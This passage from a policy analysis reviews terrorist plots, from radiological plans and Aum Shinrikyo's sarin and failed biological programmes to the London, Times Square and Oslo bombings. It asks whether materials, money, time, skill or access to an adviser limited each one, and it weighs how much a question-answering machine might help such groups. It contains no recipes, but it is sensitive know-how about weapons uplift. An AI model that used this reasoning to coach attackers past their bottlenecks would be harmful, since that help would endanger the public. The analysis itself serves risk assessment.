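Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group has one chance in a thousand of getting the material and one in ten of managing everything else. Its overall chance is then one in ten thousand. Perfect instructions and teaching could raise that to one in a thousand at most. A stolen supply of material would raise it to one in ten, even if nobody in the group learned anything new.

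Governments also focus on fissile material because they can count it, lock it up and track it, whereas they can't recall a published book. Officials would concentrate on guarding material even if skill were almost as serious an obstacle, since they have no comparable way to guard skill. This focus is therefore good evidence that material is a barrier, but weaker evidence that the other barriers are low.

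The National Academies worry that the technical information available online could encourage groups to seek nuclear material. This would raise the number of attempts without making any one of them likely to succeed. The Justice Department counted threats, not attempts to get material, so its figures can't show whether this has happened.

### Radiological cases

A radiological device needs no fissile material. A "dirty bomb" uses ordinary explosives to spread a radioactive substance, such as those used in hospitals, laboratories and factories. The National Academies consider a dirty bomb more likely than a terrorist nuclear weapon because the ingredients are easier to obtain. They also consider it far less dangerous to life, although it could cause fear and heavy economic losses. If a lack of fissile material is what stops nuclear terrorists, people should get further with radiological projects.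 Three people who tried to collect radioactive material, or planned to, provide a little evidence on this.

David Hahn, a teenager in suburban Detroit, wanted to build a small nuclear reactor and did not intend to hurt anyone. The journalist Ken Silverstein told his story in *Harper's Magazine* in 1998. Hahn had earned a Boy Scout badge in atomic energy. He learned more from books and by writing to officials and companies while posing as a physics teacher, and many of them replied helpfully. He collected radioactive material in his mother's garden shed, extracting it from products sold to the public.

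Police discovered Hahn by accident in August 1994. Officers answering a call about a suspected theft searched his car, and he told them that some of its contents were radioactive. The federal Environmental Protection Agency later judged the shed a hazard to the neighbourhood, and in 1995 its workers dismantled it and sent the remains to a radioactive waste site. According to Silverstein, Hahn never had nearly enough material for a reactor.

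Hahn's failure to build a reactor supports the view that material was the limit. He had patience and a surprising number of willing advisers, and he still could not collect what he needed. The contamination in his shed suggests otherwise, because he had gathered enough material to bring in the federal government, and regulators had not expected a private person to manage that. But he was not trying to make a weapon, so his case can't show how far someone with that aim would have got. Such a person might have had more money and help, but would also have had more reason to fear that a correspondent would call the police.

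James Cummings, who admired the Nazis, lived in Belfast, Maine, on a large income from a family trust. In December 2008 his wife Amber shot him dead after he had abused her for years. Police who searched the house found literature on dirty bombs and small amounts of radioactive material. The find became widely known in early 2009 through a leaked intelligence report. According to press reports at the time, state officials said the public had not been in danger.

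The Cummings case is very weak evidence that a lack of material, or any other single limit, held him back. He had published texts, a little material of low hazard, and the money to buy more of either. But nobody established how well he understood what he had read, or whether he would have gone on to build anything. No court tried him, and his death ended whatever he was planning. The case is better evidence that the record of plots is incomplete. Investigators learned of his collection only because they were investigating a killing, and without that killing Cummings might never have appeared in any count of plots.

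Dhiren Barot was the only one of the three with an organisation behind him. He had grown up in London, converted to Islam and attended militant training camps abroad. He did his research partly in libraries and wrote up his plans as proposals for al-Qaeda's leaders in Pakistan. The main proposal was for conventional explosions in London, and a separate document proposed a radiological device. British officers were already watching him in the summer of 2004, when investigators in Pakistan found his proposals on a seized computer. Police arrested him that August.

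Barot pleaded guilty in 2006 to conspiracy to murder. Prosecutors told the court that experts thought the radiological device was unlikely to kill anyone, though it would have spread fear and disruption. They did not dispute the defence's statement that he had received no funding and had not acquired any vehicles or bomb-making materials. The judge sentenced him to life with a minimum of 40 years. In 2007 the Court of Appeal reduced the minimum to 30, partly because the conspiracy had not reached the stage of an attempt and nobody could be certain the plans would have worked.

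Of the three, Barot most resembles the determined planner officials fear, and he had no materials. His case fits the claim that material was the limit, but he also had no money, and the police stopped him before he had seriously tried to get either. If the experts were right that his device was unlikely to kill anyone even as planned, then collecting everything on his list probably would not have given him a deadly weapon. His plan may have been poor, or such devices may not be very lethal. The National Academies rate them as far less lethal than nuclear weapons, whoever has them. Neither court had to decide which explanation was right, and neither found that better information would have made Barot more dangerous.

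## Aum Shinrikyo: a chemical weapon that killed and biological weapons that did not

Unlike Dhiren Barot, who had no money or materials and was being watched by police, the Japanese religious sect Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of both, and for years the police hardly troubled it. In March 1995 its members released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo underground and killed 13 people. The sect had also worked on biological weapons, on and off, since 1990, but as far as anyone knows these never hurt anyone.

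Aum's leader ordered both chemical and biological weapons, and the two programmes shared funding and some staff. Money and freedom from police interference therefore can't by themselves explain why only the chemical programme killed people. This is close to the comparison Rodrik recommends, though the programmes differed in more than the type of weapon.

Much of the detailed evidence comes from interviews with former members, some of them on death row. A team led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, began the interviews in 2008 and published its findings in *Aum Shinrikyo* by Yuki, Hough and colleagues (2011) and a revised edition, *オウム真理教* (the sect's name in Japanese) by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012). The prison allowed an hour for each interview and no recordings, and the head of the biological programme refused to take part. The team changed its mind between editions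 even about whether the sect's chemical weapons factory had ever produced any sarin, and now thinks the factory had not.

### A rich sect with few enemies in the police

The sect's founder, Chizuo Matsumoto, was a partly blind acupuncturist who opened a yoga school in Tokyo in 1984 and later renamed himself Shoko Asahara. His group was peaceful at first. It had about 1,300 members in 1987 and 4,000 by the end of 1989. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, by 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, some two dozen properties there, and offices in Germany, Russia and the United States. US Senate investigators put its total resources at more than $1 billion, while a glossary published with Bleek's article puts them at $300 million to $1 billion. Even $300 million is far more than anyone else in the cases so far had, apart from governments.

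Some of this wealth came from members who took vows as monks or nuns and had to hand over everything they owned. In 1989 Tokyo recognised the sect as a religious corporation, which gave it tax advantages and some legal protection. Zanders (1999), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, adds that Japanese officials generally avoided interfering with religious bodies because of the persecutions before 1945. He also describes repeated drives to recruit promising young scientists from Japan's leading institutes.

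By then the sect's leaders had committed murder. Japan's Ministry of Justice lists the strangling of a follower who wanted to leave, in February 1989, and the murder that November of the family of a lawyer who represented members' relatives. A sect badge lay in the lawyer's flat, but the police did not visit the sect until 16 days later, and by then Asahara was in Germany.

In February 1990 Asahara and 24 of his followers stood for parliament. The campaign cost about $7 million, and Asahara received 1,783 votes. Soon afterwards he ordered his followers to obtain a biological weapon. The Tokyo attack came five years after that order, whereas the average plot in Kaplan's American sample lasted 270 days.

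### The virologist and the chemist

Seiichi Endo ran the biological programme. He had studied at an agricultural and veterinary university and begun doctoral research on viruses at Kyoto, but left before finishing to join the sect. The weapons he was supposed to make depended on bacteria, and Danzig and colleagues judge that his knowledge of bacteria was more conceptual than practical. He owed his high rank largely to his religious standing and his success in raising money, and that rank helped him keep his programme through years of failure.

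The biological programme failed at several stages, but the sect attacked repeatedly without checking that its product was dangerous. Some members suspected it was harmless when they accidentally inhaled it and did not fall ill. Nobody outside the sect realised at the time that biological attacks had taken place.

Masami Tsuchiya, the chemist, had a master's degree from the University of Tsukuba and became a monk in 1991. In 1993 Hideo Murai, a physicist who supervised the sect's scientific projects, told him that enemies might attack with chemical weapons and that the sect needed to be able to recognise them. Tsuchiya went back to his university's library and read the published literature. He made his first small amount of sarin that summer. He told the interviewers he had believed the work was defensive.

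Danzig and colleagues concluded that Tsuchiya had adapted well-known procedures from published work. They found no evidence for some writers' suspicion that Russian experts had given the sect its method. If they are right, the public literature was enough for a trained chemist with a good laboratory.

Aum did not get much further than the laboratory. Murai wanted production on a military scale, and the sect built a factory that cost an estimated $30 million, including its contents. About a hundred members eventually worked there. The factory leaked, had accidents and never made a finished weapon. Tomomasa Nakagawa, Asahara's personal doctor and a participant in both programmes, blamed the men in charge for not knowing how to manage such a project. Zanders points to the sect's reliance on relatively unskilled believers to run and maintain its installations.

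The sect had the same published chemistry in its laboratory and its factory. The factory had more money and labour, but only the laboratory succeeded, and it produced all the sarin used in the attacks. At the larger scale, the sect lacked engineering and management experience.

Aum's record with chemical weapons is also patchier than the Tokyo attack suggests. Nakagawa listed twelve chemical attacks between 1993 and 1995, most of them attempts on individual critics or rivals, and people died in three. The worst before Tokyo was in Matsumoto in June 1994, where the sect wanted to kill judges who were about to rule against it in a lawsuit. The judges survived, but eight other people died. The police focused their investigation on one of the victims because they had found weedkiller in his house.

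### Rank, haste and fear

Danzig and colleagues write that the sect had ample funds and hardly any difficulty getting the relevant information or the materials its leaders wanted. It was short of people with the right practical experience. Because it had to keep its weapons secret, it could not advertise for specialists as a company would, so it chose whoever seemed the nearest fit among the believers it already trusted.

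That is why a virologist worked with bacteria. It is also why a small inner circle, which Bleek puts at about a dozen people, did much of the research, supervised production and carried out the attacks themselves. Zanders thinks this lack of specialisation explains many of the mistakes, because the scientists who developed the weapons had no experience of planning an operation.

Danzig's team attributes some of the accidents and failures to Asahara's reckless demands for immediate attacks. Nakagawa said that the sect's activities simply followed Asahara's moods. According to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Asahara's lieutenants often exaggerated the progress of their projects to win his favour.

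Members who saw problems did sometimes speak up. Before an attack in December 1993, one member warned Murai that the vehicle they were preparing would endanger its own crew. Murai told him to carry on. The warning proved correct. The attackers fled, and one nearly died of poisoning. The following April, Tsuchiya protested to Murai about a technical decision about sarin production, and Murai reprimanded him severely. Tsuchiya believed he lost the argument because of his low position.

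The police also disrupted the sect's work, often unintentionally. In October 1990, after protests by neighbours of a site the sect had bought, police arrested three of its leaders over the purchase, which they suspected was fraudulent. Expecting a full search, the sect removed every trace of its chemical and biological work from the site. The feud with the neighbours grew worse while the three were in custody, and the feud and related court cases took up the time of the same few leaders who were supposed to be making weapons. Endo's programme did not resume until 1992.

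The same thing happened on a larger scale in January 1995, when newspapers reported that investigators had found chemical traces near the sect's compound. The leaders ordered their illegal chemicals destroyed, disguised the factory and put a statue of the Buddha at its entrance. They barred Tsuchiya and others from chemical weapons work. The sect lost about two months and nearly everything it had made.

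### What the Tokyo attack achieved

The police could not prosecute anyone for the traces, because Japan had no law against making poison gas. Then fingerprints connected a member of the sect to a kidnapping, which gave the police grounds for a raid, and they set it for 22 March. The sect's leaders heard about the raid and on 18 March planned an attack on underground lines that ran near police headquarters. They chose the morning of the 20th, when officers would be arriving for work.

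Tsuchiya was called away from another task and had to produce sarin in a hurry from the little material that had escaped destruction. This sarin was much weaker than the sarin used at Matsumoto, but it still killed 13 people and sent about 6,000 to hospital. Danzig's team thinks only a few hundred of these suffered serious physical harm, although some still had problems with memory and movement years later.

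The team believes that the leaders hoped for a catastrophe that would confirm Asahara's prophecies and allow them to seize power. Instead, the police arrested Asahara and his lieutenants, a few smaller attacks failed to kill anyone, and the weapons programmes ended. The organisation survived in a reduced form. The Council on Foreign Relations cites an American government estimate of 1,500 remaining members, in two factions that the Japanese authorities still watch.

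Fear of the police made the sect throw away its better sarin and then, within three months, provoked the attack. Danzig's team thinks more people would have died if the sect had kept its earlier stock. For this attack, at least, the sect's constraint was time. Tsuchiya already knew how to make purer sarin, so a few undisturbed weeks would have helped him more than better instructions.

### Following a recipe, growing an organism

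Danzig explains the contrast by saying that chemistry can be learned from paper to a greater extent than biology can. At the study's launch, he said that an "appropriately trained" chemist can follow the recipe, whereas growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel". The study compares biological production to a sport or a foreign language, which a person can begin to learn from books but can't master that way.

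The team gives three more reasons. Engineers who understand chemical production are more common than those who understand biological production. Buying chemicals with lawful uses without attracting attention was easier than obtaining a dangerous organism. And the sect could find out fairly quickly how good its chemical product was, but never really knew how good its biological one was. That last difference matters a great deal to beginners, who learn very little from practice if they can't tell whether an attempt has worked.

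These arguments are plausible, but the sect is weak evidence for them because it offers only one chemist and one biologist to compare. Tsuchiya, the chemist, was unusually able and worked in his own field, while Endo was less able and worked outside his. If the sect had recruited a good bacteriologist and a mediocre chemist, the results might have been closer, or even reversed. Danzig's team accepts that the gap in ability affected the outcome but thinks the general reasons mattered more. That judgement depends on knowledge of the two fields, because this case alone can't support it. The team also says that a terrorist group with many trained biologists would be a serious worry, so it does not regard the difficulty as permanent.

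Danzig's remark about recipes applies to people with relevant experience. Tsuchiya could use the literature because years at university had taught him how to work in a laboratory. His success doesn't show that an untrained person could have done the same with the same articles, and at the factory the articles did little to help people who lacked the relevant experience.

On this account, an expert on call would have added little in the chemical laboratory, where one summer of reading had been enough. The expert could have helped the factory's managers more, since they were attempting something none of them had done before. The benefit to Endo is harder to judge. More reading would hardly have helped him, but feedback on his own results might have, and only laboratory trials can show how much.

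### Too many reasons to fail

Bleek, who worked on the early stages of Danzig's project, puts less weight on any single obstacle and describes the biological failure as overdetermined. The sect probably never obtained a dangerous organism. If it had, he thinks it would have struggled to grow the organism, and its members would almost certainly have exposed themselves. Even then, its methods of spreading the product would have made few people ill, if any.

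If that is right, an adviser would have had to help at every stage, but the help need not have been perfect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group has one chance in ten of succeeding at each of three stages, or one in a thousand overall. Perfect advice about one stage raises this to one in a hundred. Mediocre advice about all three, enough to bring each chance up to a half, raises it to one in eight. A group in the sect's position would therefore gain more from mediocre help with every stage than from perfect help with one, and a manual on a single topic doesn't offer that breadth.

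Bleek also thinks that the sect's troubles had as much to do with its bungling as with the inherent difficulty of the task, and that later groups may be less inept. A competent adviser could not have removed the inherent difficulty, but might have caught much of the bungling. So the more the bungling was to blame, the more expert criticism would have helped the sect, provided that its leaders had listened.

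Nobody can measure the share, because Endo has not given the interviewers his account and his colleagues disagreed about what went wrong. Bleek calls the causes of the failure somewhat ambiguous. He also warns against generalising from such an odd group, whose members planned weapons based on science fiction and visited an archive in Serbia to read about earthquake machines.

### Whether anyone would have listened

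The third explanation is the way the sect was organised. Zanders, writing more than a decade before the prison interviews appeared, blamed internal secrecy and the practice of choosing staff for their devotion. Danzig and colleagues add that secrecy made it hard to get a second opinion. When the biological attacks failed, Endo and others disagreed about which stage of the work was at fault. The sect could not ask an outside specialist who was right, because asking would have exposed it.

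A machine that answers questions would have eased this difficulty more directly than any of the sect's others. The sect had money to hire experts but no safe way to consult them. A private source of criticism would have made secrecy less of a handicap, although whoever ran the machine would have had a record of the questions. The sect was afraid to order organisms from a collection because somebody might trace the purchase, so it might have been just as nervous about leaving that record.

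There is also good evidence that advice was not enough. Murai ignored a correct warning about the vehicle and reprimanded the sect's best chemist, who worked for him, for objecting. Rank in the sect came from spiritual achievement, and members treated the leader's orders as the will of a god, so an outside opinion would have had only as much authority as a superior chose to give it. It could not have made Murai patient or Asahara realistic, though it might still have helped someone like Tsuchiya do his own work better.

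A lone builder would have no superior to overrule him and no lieutenants to exaggerate their progress, but he would also lack the sect's money and a colleague with a chemistry degree. The sect's case is therefore weak evidence of how far he would get with a good adviser. It is better evidence about groups that already have money and some trained people. For those groups, the organisational explanation suggests that the value of advice depends heavily on who receives it.

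Reader (2012), in *Globally Aum*, notes that the sect remained the "public face" of chemical and biological terrorism for security services and policymakers even after the attacks of September 2001. That is a lot of influence for one unusual case. People have also drawn opposite lessons from it. Asahara came to suspect that American warnings about biological weapons were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. Danzig's team, looking at the same failures, was struck that the sect kept trying and learned something from each attempt.

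Fox News quotes the study's conclusion that "terrorists need time", which they will spend on trial and error. A group that lacks the skill can sometimes acquire it this way. Nakagawa believed the sect would have achieved mass production within a few more years. If advice shortens this process, it most helps groups that expect the police to find them.

Few later groups could expect as much time as Aum Shinrikyo had. Danzig's team thinks police are now much less likely to overlook a factory of that size, but warns that smaller production is easier to hide. After the attack, Japan made it a crime to produce or possess chemical weapons, so its police could now act on chemical traces in the soil without waiting for a kidnapping.

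## London in 2005 and 2007: bombers with different training

Aum Shinrikyo had money and years with little police interference, but nobody to teach its members what they found hardest. The British plots of the following decade show more of what a teacher can add. On 7 July 2005 four suicide bombers killed 52 people on three London Underground trains and a bus. Two weeks later, on 21 July, four other men attempted a similar attack, but their devices failed. In June 2007 two men left car bombs in central London. These also failed, and the next day the men drove a third vehicle into the terminal at Glasgow Airport.

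All three groups lived in the same country, under much the same laws and facing the same security services, so they are easier to compare than a Japanese sect and a recluse in Maine. Members of the 7 July group had trained in Pakistan, but the trial of the 21 July bombers made it much harder to argue that training explained the groups' different results.

### Five months and £8,000

The government published its account of the 2005 attack as the House of Commons' *Report of the Official Account of the Bombings in London* (2006). Mohammed Siddique Khan, 30, led the group, and Shehzad Tanweer, 22, was his right-hand man. Khan was believed to have had some relevant training near the Afghan border during a two-week visit in July 2003. Both men were in Pakistan from November 2004 to February 2005. The government had no firm evidence of what they did there, but thought they had probably met al-Qaeda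 figures. It also cautioned that a "training camp" in that region was sometimes just a few people meeting where nobody would notice them.

The two men seem to have begun planning soon after they came home. They had left their jobs and could work on the plot more or less full time. They rented a flat in a part of Leeds where nobody knew them, and they could buy everything they needed openly. The government thought they had probably carried out at least one test, though it didn't know when or where.

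It put the total cost, including the overseas trips, at less than £8,000. Khan seems to have provided most of this. He had a reasonable credit rating from three years of full-time work after university, and he took out a £10,000 personal loan that he later stopped repaying. Many people with an ordinary job could raise that much. Neither money nor materials can have been very scarce for this group.

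Time was scarcer, and the group had enough of it partly by luck. MI5, the domestic security service, had seen Khan and Tanweer in 2004 with Omar Khyam, who was planning a different attack. *Could 7/7 Have Been Prevented?* (2009), a review by the Intelligence and Security Committee, the parliamentary body that oversees the intelligence agencies, explains that MI5 did not do more about the two men because it had too many other people to investigate. Khyam's group had over 4,000 telephone contacts. Soon after police arrested Khyam, MI5 had to move most of its investigators to Dhiren Barot's plot, and then to others, and each new threat lowered the priority of the old contacts.

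Khyam's own plot had both material and expert advice. An electronics specialist flew in from Canada to help him. But staff at a storage depot had become suspicious and called the police, and MI5 secretly replaced the group's material with something harmless that no expert advice could have made work.

### How much expertise the bombs needed

Two official documents on the 7 July bombings, both published in May 2006, seem to disagree about what the bombers needed to know. The government accepted that they might have learned from open sources, but thought it more likely that someone with experience had advised them, because the work was dangerous and easy to get wrong. The Intelligence and Security Committee (2006), which agreed its report without having seen the government's account, wrote that making the explosive was dangerous but "does not require a great deal of expertise".

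The disagreement is narrower than those passages suggest. The government also wrote that "no great expertise is required" to assemble such a device. The committee reported that the intelligence agencies believed Khan and Tanweer had probably received some operational training in Pakistan and might have had advice or direction from people there shortly before the attack. Both documents therefore describe a fairly undemanding task and a group that probably had help with it. The committee didn't address whether the bombers could have managed with published material alone.

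The two judgements are broadly compatible, because the expertise may be modest and still hard for a beginner to acquire alone, especially if a mistake could kill him.

Later evidence strengthened the case that someone had taught the group. The Independent reported that Clifford Todd, a forensic explosives expert, agreed at the inquests that the four men would have needed "guidance and instruction from elsewhere". By 2009 the agencies believed, but were not certain, that al-Qaeda members overseas had directed the bombers in some way.

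Todd also thought that nobody, in Britain or abroad, had used this type of device before. If he was right, the teacher may have supplied some information that could have been written down but that the bombers would have struggled to find in a library. The Justice Department's count of printed manuals in 1997 showed that bomb instructions in general were plentiful, but not that they were plentiful for every design. So the teacher's contribution can't all be attributed to skill, and nobody outside the plot can say how much of it was skill.

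### The second group had been to Pakistan too

The committee said in its 2006 report that the agencies had no evidence of direct links between the two July groups. Contempt rules kept it from discussing the second group in detail because the suspects had not yet been tried. A reader of the report could conclude that the 21 July men had copied an attack they saw on the news.

The trial contradicted that idea. Muktar Said Ibrahim, the ringleader, had travelled to Pakistan in December 2004, while Khan and Tanweer were there. According to The Independent's *Failed 21/7 bombers given 40 years' jail for mass murder attempt* (2007), the judge, Mr Justice Fulford, accepted that Ibrahim had gone to learn how to make the bombs. Security sources told the newspaper they believed he had attended the same camp as Tanweer. The Irish Times' *London July 21st suicide bomb plotters sentenced to serve at least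 40 years* reports the judge's remark that Ibrahim had done weapons training in 2003. The title of grough's *Life sentences for bombers who trained in Lakeland* (2007) indicates that the bombers also trained in the Lake District, though that training is unlikely to have taught them to build a bomb.

Fulford concluded that the two groups were "parallel but separate teams" under al-Qaeda's overall control, Dawn reported. He called the second attack a "very nearly successful" attempt at mass murder. The defendants had claimed that their devices were a protest and were never meant to explode. The jury convicted four of them of conspiracy to murder, and Fulford dismissed the claim as "a tissue of lies". Their intent matters for the comparison because a hoax device that doesn't explode hasn't failed. A fifth man had abandoned his device, so the group lost one attacker before skill became a factor.

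Both groups therefore had a member who had been to Pakistan to learn. The best available account of how they then differed comes from al-Qaeda. In 2011 German investigators found a store of its documents hidden on a data chip. Western security services believe that Rashid Rauf wrote one of them, a 46-page report on several plots. Rauf was a Briton who had fled to Pakistan in 2002 and become a go-between for al-Qaeda's leaders. The Combating Terrorism Center's *A Biography of Rashid Rauf* summarises what he wrote about London.

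Rauf took Khan and Tanweer to a senior al-Qaeda figure, who persuaded them to attack Britain. Rauf then escorted them around the tribal areas for explosives training. He meant to travel back with them but couldn't get a clean passport in time, so he managed the plot from Pakistan by internet messages, email and mobile phone, and helped the two men when they ran into problems.

Ibrahim arrived with two other Britons, who both died in an accident during explosives training, so he was the only one to come home. Rauf had spent less time with this group, and he had to hurry Ibrahim out of the country before his visa expired. Ibrahim sent a note to say he had arrived safely and then stopped answering through the agreed channels. Rauf eventually reached him through other people, but learned only that the operation was going ahead.

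Rauf believed contact made the difference, because he could help Khan through his difficulties but couldn't help Ibrahim. CNN, whose journalists read the document, reported that both groups used the same instructions and ran into the same problem, but that only Khan's group could ask Rauf about it.

If this is accurate, it is close to the comparison Rodrik recommends for finding a binding constraint. The two groups had the same instructions, similar training and the same kind of target, but differed in their access to someone who could answer questions. Better written instructions might also have helped Ibrahim if they had covered the difficulty he met, but the same text was enough for the group that could ask about it.

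Rauf may have overstated his own role. He was reporting on his own work and had a motive to make himself look indispensable. He also had a motive to be accurate, since the report would help later plotters only if it was right about what went wrong, but people often misjudge their own importance in good faith. The groups also differed in ways other than the messages. Two trained men returned to Leeds and could check each other's work, while Ibrahim was the only survivor of his party. His stay had been more hurried, and his teachers had given him less attention. With only two groups to compare, nobody can separate the effect of these differences from the effect of the messages.

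Rauf's advice is still a difficulty for the view that words are of little use to a beginner, because once Khan was back in Britain, Rauf could advise him only by phone or in typed messages. However, Khan had already had some practice under a teacher, so he could probably describe his problem and understand the reply. The case suggests that remote answers can help a great deal when someone has had a lesson, but it is much weaker evidence about people who have had none.

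### An engineer and a doctor

The men behind the 2007 attacks were better educated than most of the people in this history. Bilal Abdulla was a hospital doctor, and Kafeel Ahmed was an engineer who had been studying for a doctorate. Their two car bombs in London's West End did not go off. The next day they attacked Glasgow Airport. Ahmed died of his burns, and no one else was killed. In December 2008, a jury convicted Abdulla of conspiracy to murder and acquitted another doctor.

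Nobody has shown publicly that either attacker had been taught to make bombs, as Khan had, or had an adviser to call on. They also had only about a day to apply anything they might have learned from the first failure. The failed London cars had left the police with two vehicles full of evidence, and the men can hardly have expected to stay free for long.

The political scientist Michael Kenney uses this case to argue that well-educated people don't necessarily make good terrorists. In the National Institute of Justice's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010), he writes that the doctors lacked the bomb-making skills of the "petty criminals" who had attacked London two years earlier.

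The contrast is overstated. Khan was a graduate who had held a steady job, and people who knew him saw him as a role model for the young. Ahmed was an engineer, not a doctor, and engineering sounds like a more useful background for the task than anything the 2005 bombers had studied. His failure strengthens Kenney's main point, because it suggests that a technical education is a poor substitute for practice at the particular job. Seiichi Endo, the virologist whom Aum Shinrikyo put in charge of bacteria, had much the same trouble.

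A commentary published less than three weeks after the attacks took a similar view. RSIS's *The Internet and Do-It-Yourself Jihadism* (2007), by Bernard Loo of a Singapore security studies institute, argues that reading a bomb manual no more makes someone a bomb-maker than reading a great chef's cookbook makes them a great chef. Loo concluded that home-grown amateur terrorism was less likely than people feared. He also doubted that many amateurs would find the manuals, because his own online searches for jihadist organisations mostly turned up pages about them, and anyone who wanted the organisations' own material would probably have to know somebody first.

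Loo wrote before any trial, and his comparison sets the standard too high. Earning three Michelin stars takes years, but most people can cook an edible dinner from a book on the second or third try. A terrorist needs only one device that works, and may not care how well it is made. The useful question is how many tries he gets, and the men of 2007 had very few.

### What a manual leaves out

Kenney's argument also rests on five months of interviews in Britain and Spain with militants, including former Guantánamo detainees, and with dozens of police officers and intelligence analysts. He uses two Greek words to describe what he found. Techne, or abstract technique, is roughly explicit knowledge and is the same everywhere. Mētis, or practical cunning, comes from experience and varies from place to place.

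A militant can get techne from a document or an instructor, so attending a camp doesn't guarantee mētis. Some camps teach little that a manual doesn't. Kenney reports that some of them, to avoid attracting attention, let students fire a weapon or set off a bomb only on the last day, so the students go home with the theory but almost no practice.

Mētis overlaps with tacit knowledge but also includes knowing how to get by in a particular society. Two of the men first chosen as pilots for the attacks of 11 September 2001 had fought in Bosnia and trained in Afghanistan, but they found it hard even to rent a flat in California. Al-Qaeda replaced them with men who had lived in Germany for years. The group that bombed trains in Madrid in 2004 included drug dealers, whose criminal contacts led the group to a former miner who could get explosives. According to Kenney, Khan and Tanweer's training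 in Pakistan only added to what they already knew from growing up in Britain.

This wider kind of mētis explains some failures well, but it explains little of the difference between the two July groups. Ibrahim and the other convicted bombers had come to Britain as refugees and had been allowed to stay. Like Khan's group, they carried their devices onto trains and a bus without the police stopping them. The second group failed because of its devices, and knowing London better would not have fixed them.

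Kenney also describes a dilemma for militants. They have to practise to become competent, but the noise, smell or other signs of practice can alert the police. If they avoid practising to stay hidden, they make more mistakes, which also attract attention. Stricter policing therefore makes skill harder to get even when it catches nobody. It also makes the months before an arrest, discussed in connection with Kaplan's plots, less useful to a militant who is afraid to practise.

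In *Beyond the Internet*, Kenney applies this to online material. He accepts that militants share much techne online, but argues that the internet conveys little of the experience they need for an attack. He suggests this is one likely reason al-Qaeda had made so little use of the internet for training.

In *The Internet: A Virtual Training Camp?* (2008), the Norwegian terrorism researcher Anne Stenersen examined what training material was on jihadist websites, who had produced it and why. She found a vast amount of material but few organised efforts by al-Qaeda to train its followers online. She concluded that the internet was less a training camp run from above than a resource bank, which self-radicalised sympathisers maintained and used mostly on their own.

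Her findings don't establish why al-Qaeda did little online teaching. Kenney thinks it did little because online teaching doesn't work very well, but the resource bank had no teachers, so it isn't evidence of what they would have achieved. Al-Qaeda may instead have held back because it had few good instructors or feared that intelligence services would infiltrate the classes.

Kenney's argument is also about what he calls online artifacts, which are things people read or watch. Rauf's messages to Khan came over the internet too, but Khan could ask about his own difficulty and get an answer. If Rauf's account is right, the messages succeeded where the manuals had failed. Kenney's evidence is therefore good reason to doubt that online artifacts alone can make someone a bomb-maker, but it has much less bearing on correspondence with an expert.

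### Times Square

An attempt in New York five years after the London bombings shows that training and correspondence together may not be enough. On 1 May 2010 Faisal Shahzad, a naturalised American citizen born in Pakistan, left a car bomb in Times Square, but it failed. Street vendors noticed smoke and alerted the police, who arrested him two days later on an aeroplane about to leave for Dubai.

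Shahzad had most of what the other builders lacked. He held a master's degree in business and knew the country well. The Pakistani Taliban had trained him in Waziristan the previous winter and sent him about $12,000. Prosecutors said that he also exchanged information about the device with the group over the internet while he was building it. He pleaded guilty in June 2010, and a judge sentenced him to life in prison that October.

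| Attack | Known training in bomb-making | Help while building | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, 7 July 2005 | Two men, in Pakistan | Adviser in Pakistan, by phone and internet | 52 people died |
| London, 21 July 2005 | One surviving member, in Pakistan | Almost none, after contact broke down | Devices failed |
| London and Glasgow, 2007 | None publicly known | None publicly known | Car bombs failed; one attacker died |
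| Times Square, 2010 | One man, in Pakistan | Trainers in Pakistan, over the internet | Device failed |

The word "trained" in this table leaves out most of the important detail. Shahzad told the court that he spent about 40 days with the Taliban but only five of them on bomb-making, which would not count as full training in a skilled trade. He then worked alone, whereas Khan had a partner who had taken the same course. It is also unclear how good his correspondents' advice was, or whether he told them enough for them to spot a problem. A distant adviser knows only what the pupil reports, and a beginner may not notice what he should mention.

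So his failure doesn't refute Rauf's claim that contact made the difference in 2005, but it suggests that contact raises the odds of success without guaranteeing it. Khan's success is also only one case, and if his group's devices had failed too, analysts would probably have concluded that a short course and a few messages were never going to be enough. None of the inquiries or courts concluded that better published instructions would have made any of the three failed attacks succeed. For 21 July, the strongest evidence points to a man who had instructions and some training but nobody to ask when he needed help.

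## Oslo and Texas in 2011: two lone builders and the purchase of materials

On 22 July 2011 Anders Breivik left a van with a home-made bomb outside the main government building in Oslo, and the explosion killed eight people. He then killed 69 more people in a shooting on the island of Utøya, most of them young people at a Labour Party summer camp. No inquiry has found that he had a partner, an instructor or an adviser like the one who helped the London bombers of 7 July 2005.

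Five months before the Oslo attack, the FBI arrested Khalid Aldawsari, a student in Texas who was also working alone. He got his information from published sources, much as the Oslo bomber did, but he never finished a device because a chemical supplier reported one of his orders.

### Eighteen months and a farm

The 22 July Commission (22. juli-kommisjonen, 2012), an independent inquiry appointed by Norway's government, found that Breivik was an unemployed man in his thirties who lived with his mother until the last months before the attack. He had founded a farming company in 2009, and in April 2011 he leased a farm a few hours from Oslo. He lived there for 82 days and probably spent most of that time building the bomb.

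The company and the farm gave him a lawful reason for purchases that would have looked odd from a man in a city flat. The commission thought the disguise was poor. He never ploughed, let the grass grow and walked about in city clothes. A neighbouring farmer took him for a "dreamer from Oslo", a beekeeper wondered why he did no farm work, and the owner's girlfriend suspected that something was wrong, but none of them told the police.

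Investigators put his total spending at 389,020 kroner, then about £44,000, and linked 112 purchases to the attacks. The bomb cost about £15,000, nearly twice what the London bombers of 2005 spent in total. The rest went on guns, equipment and other things, some of which he never used. He had emptied his Norwegian bank accounts by April 2011 and then lived on credit cards, on which he owed 217,798 kroner by the day of the attack.

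The commission judged that Breivik probably could not have finished the bomb without those cards, so the obstacle it identified was money rather than knowledge. He told psychiatrists that he would have preferred to attack in the autumn, when more people would have been at work, but was running out of money. If that is true, the shortage did not prevent the attack but did reduce the number of people in the building.

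He also had more time than most plotters. He did 97 percent of his spending in 2010 and 2011, over about eighteen months, which is twice the average length of the American jihadist plots that Kaplan studied. Many of the plotters in START's data gave themselves away by talking, but he kept his plans to himself throughout, so other people could see only what he bought.

### A name on a list

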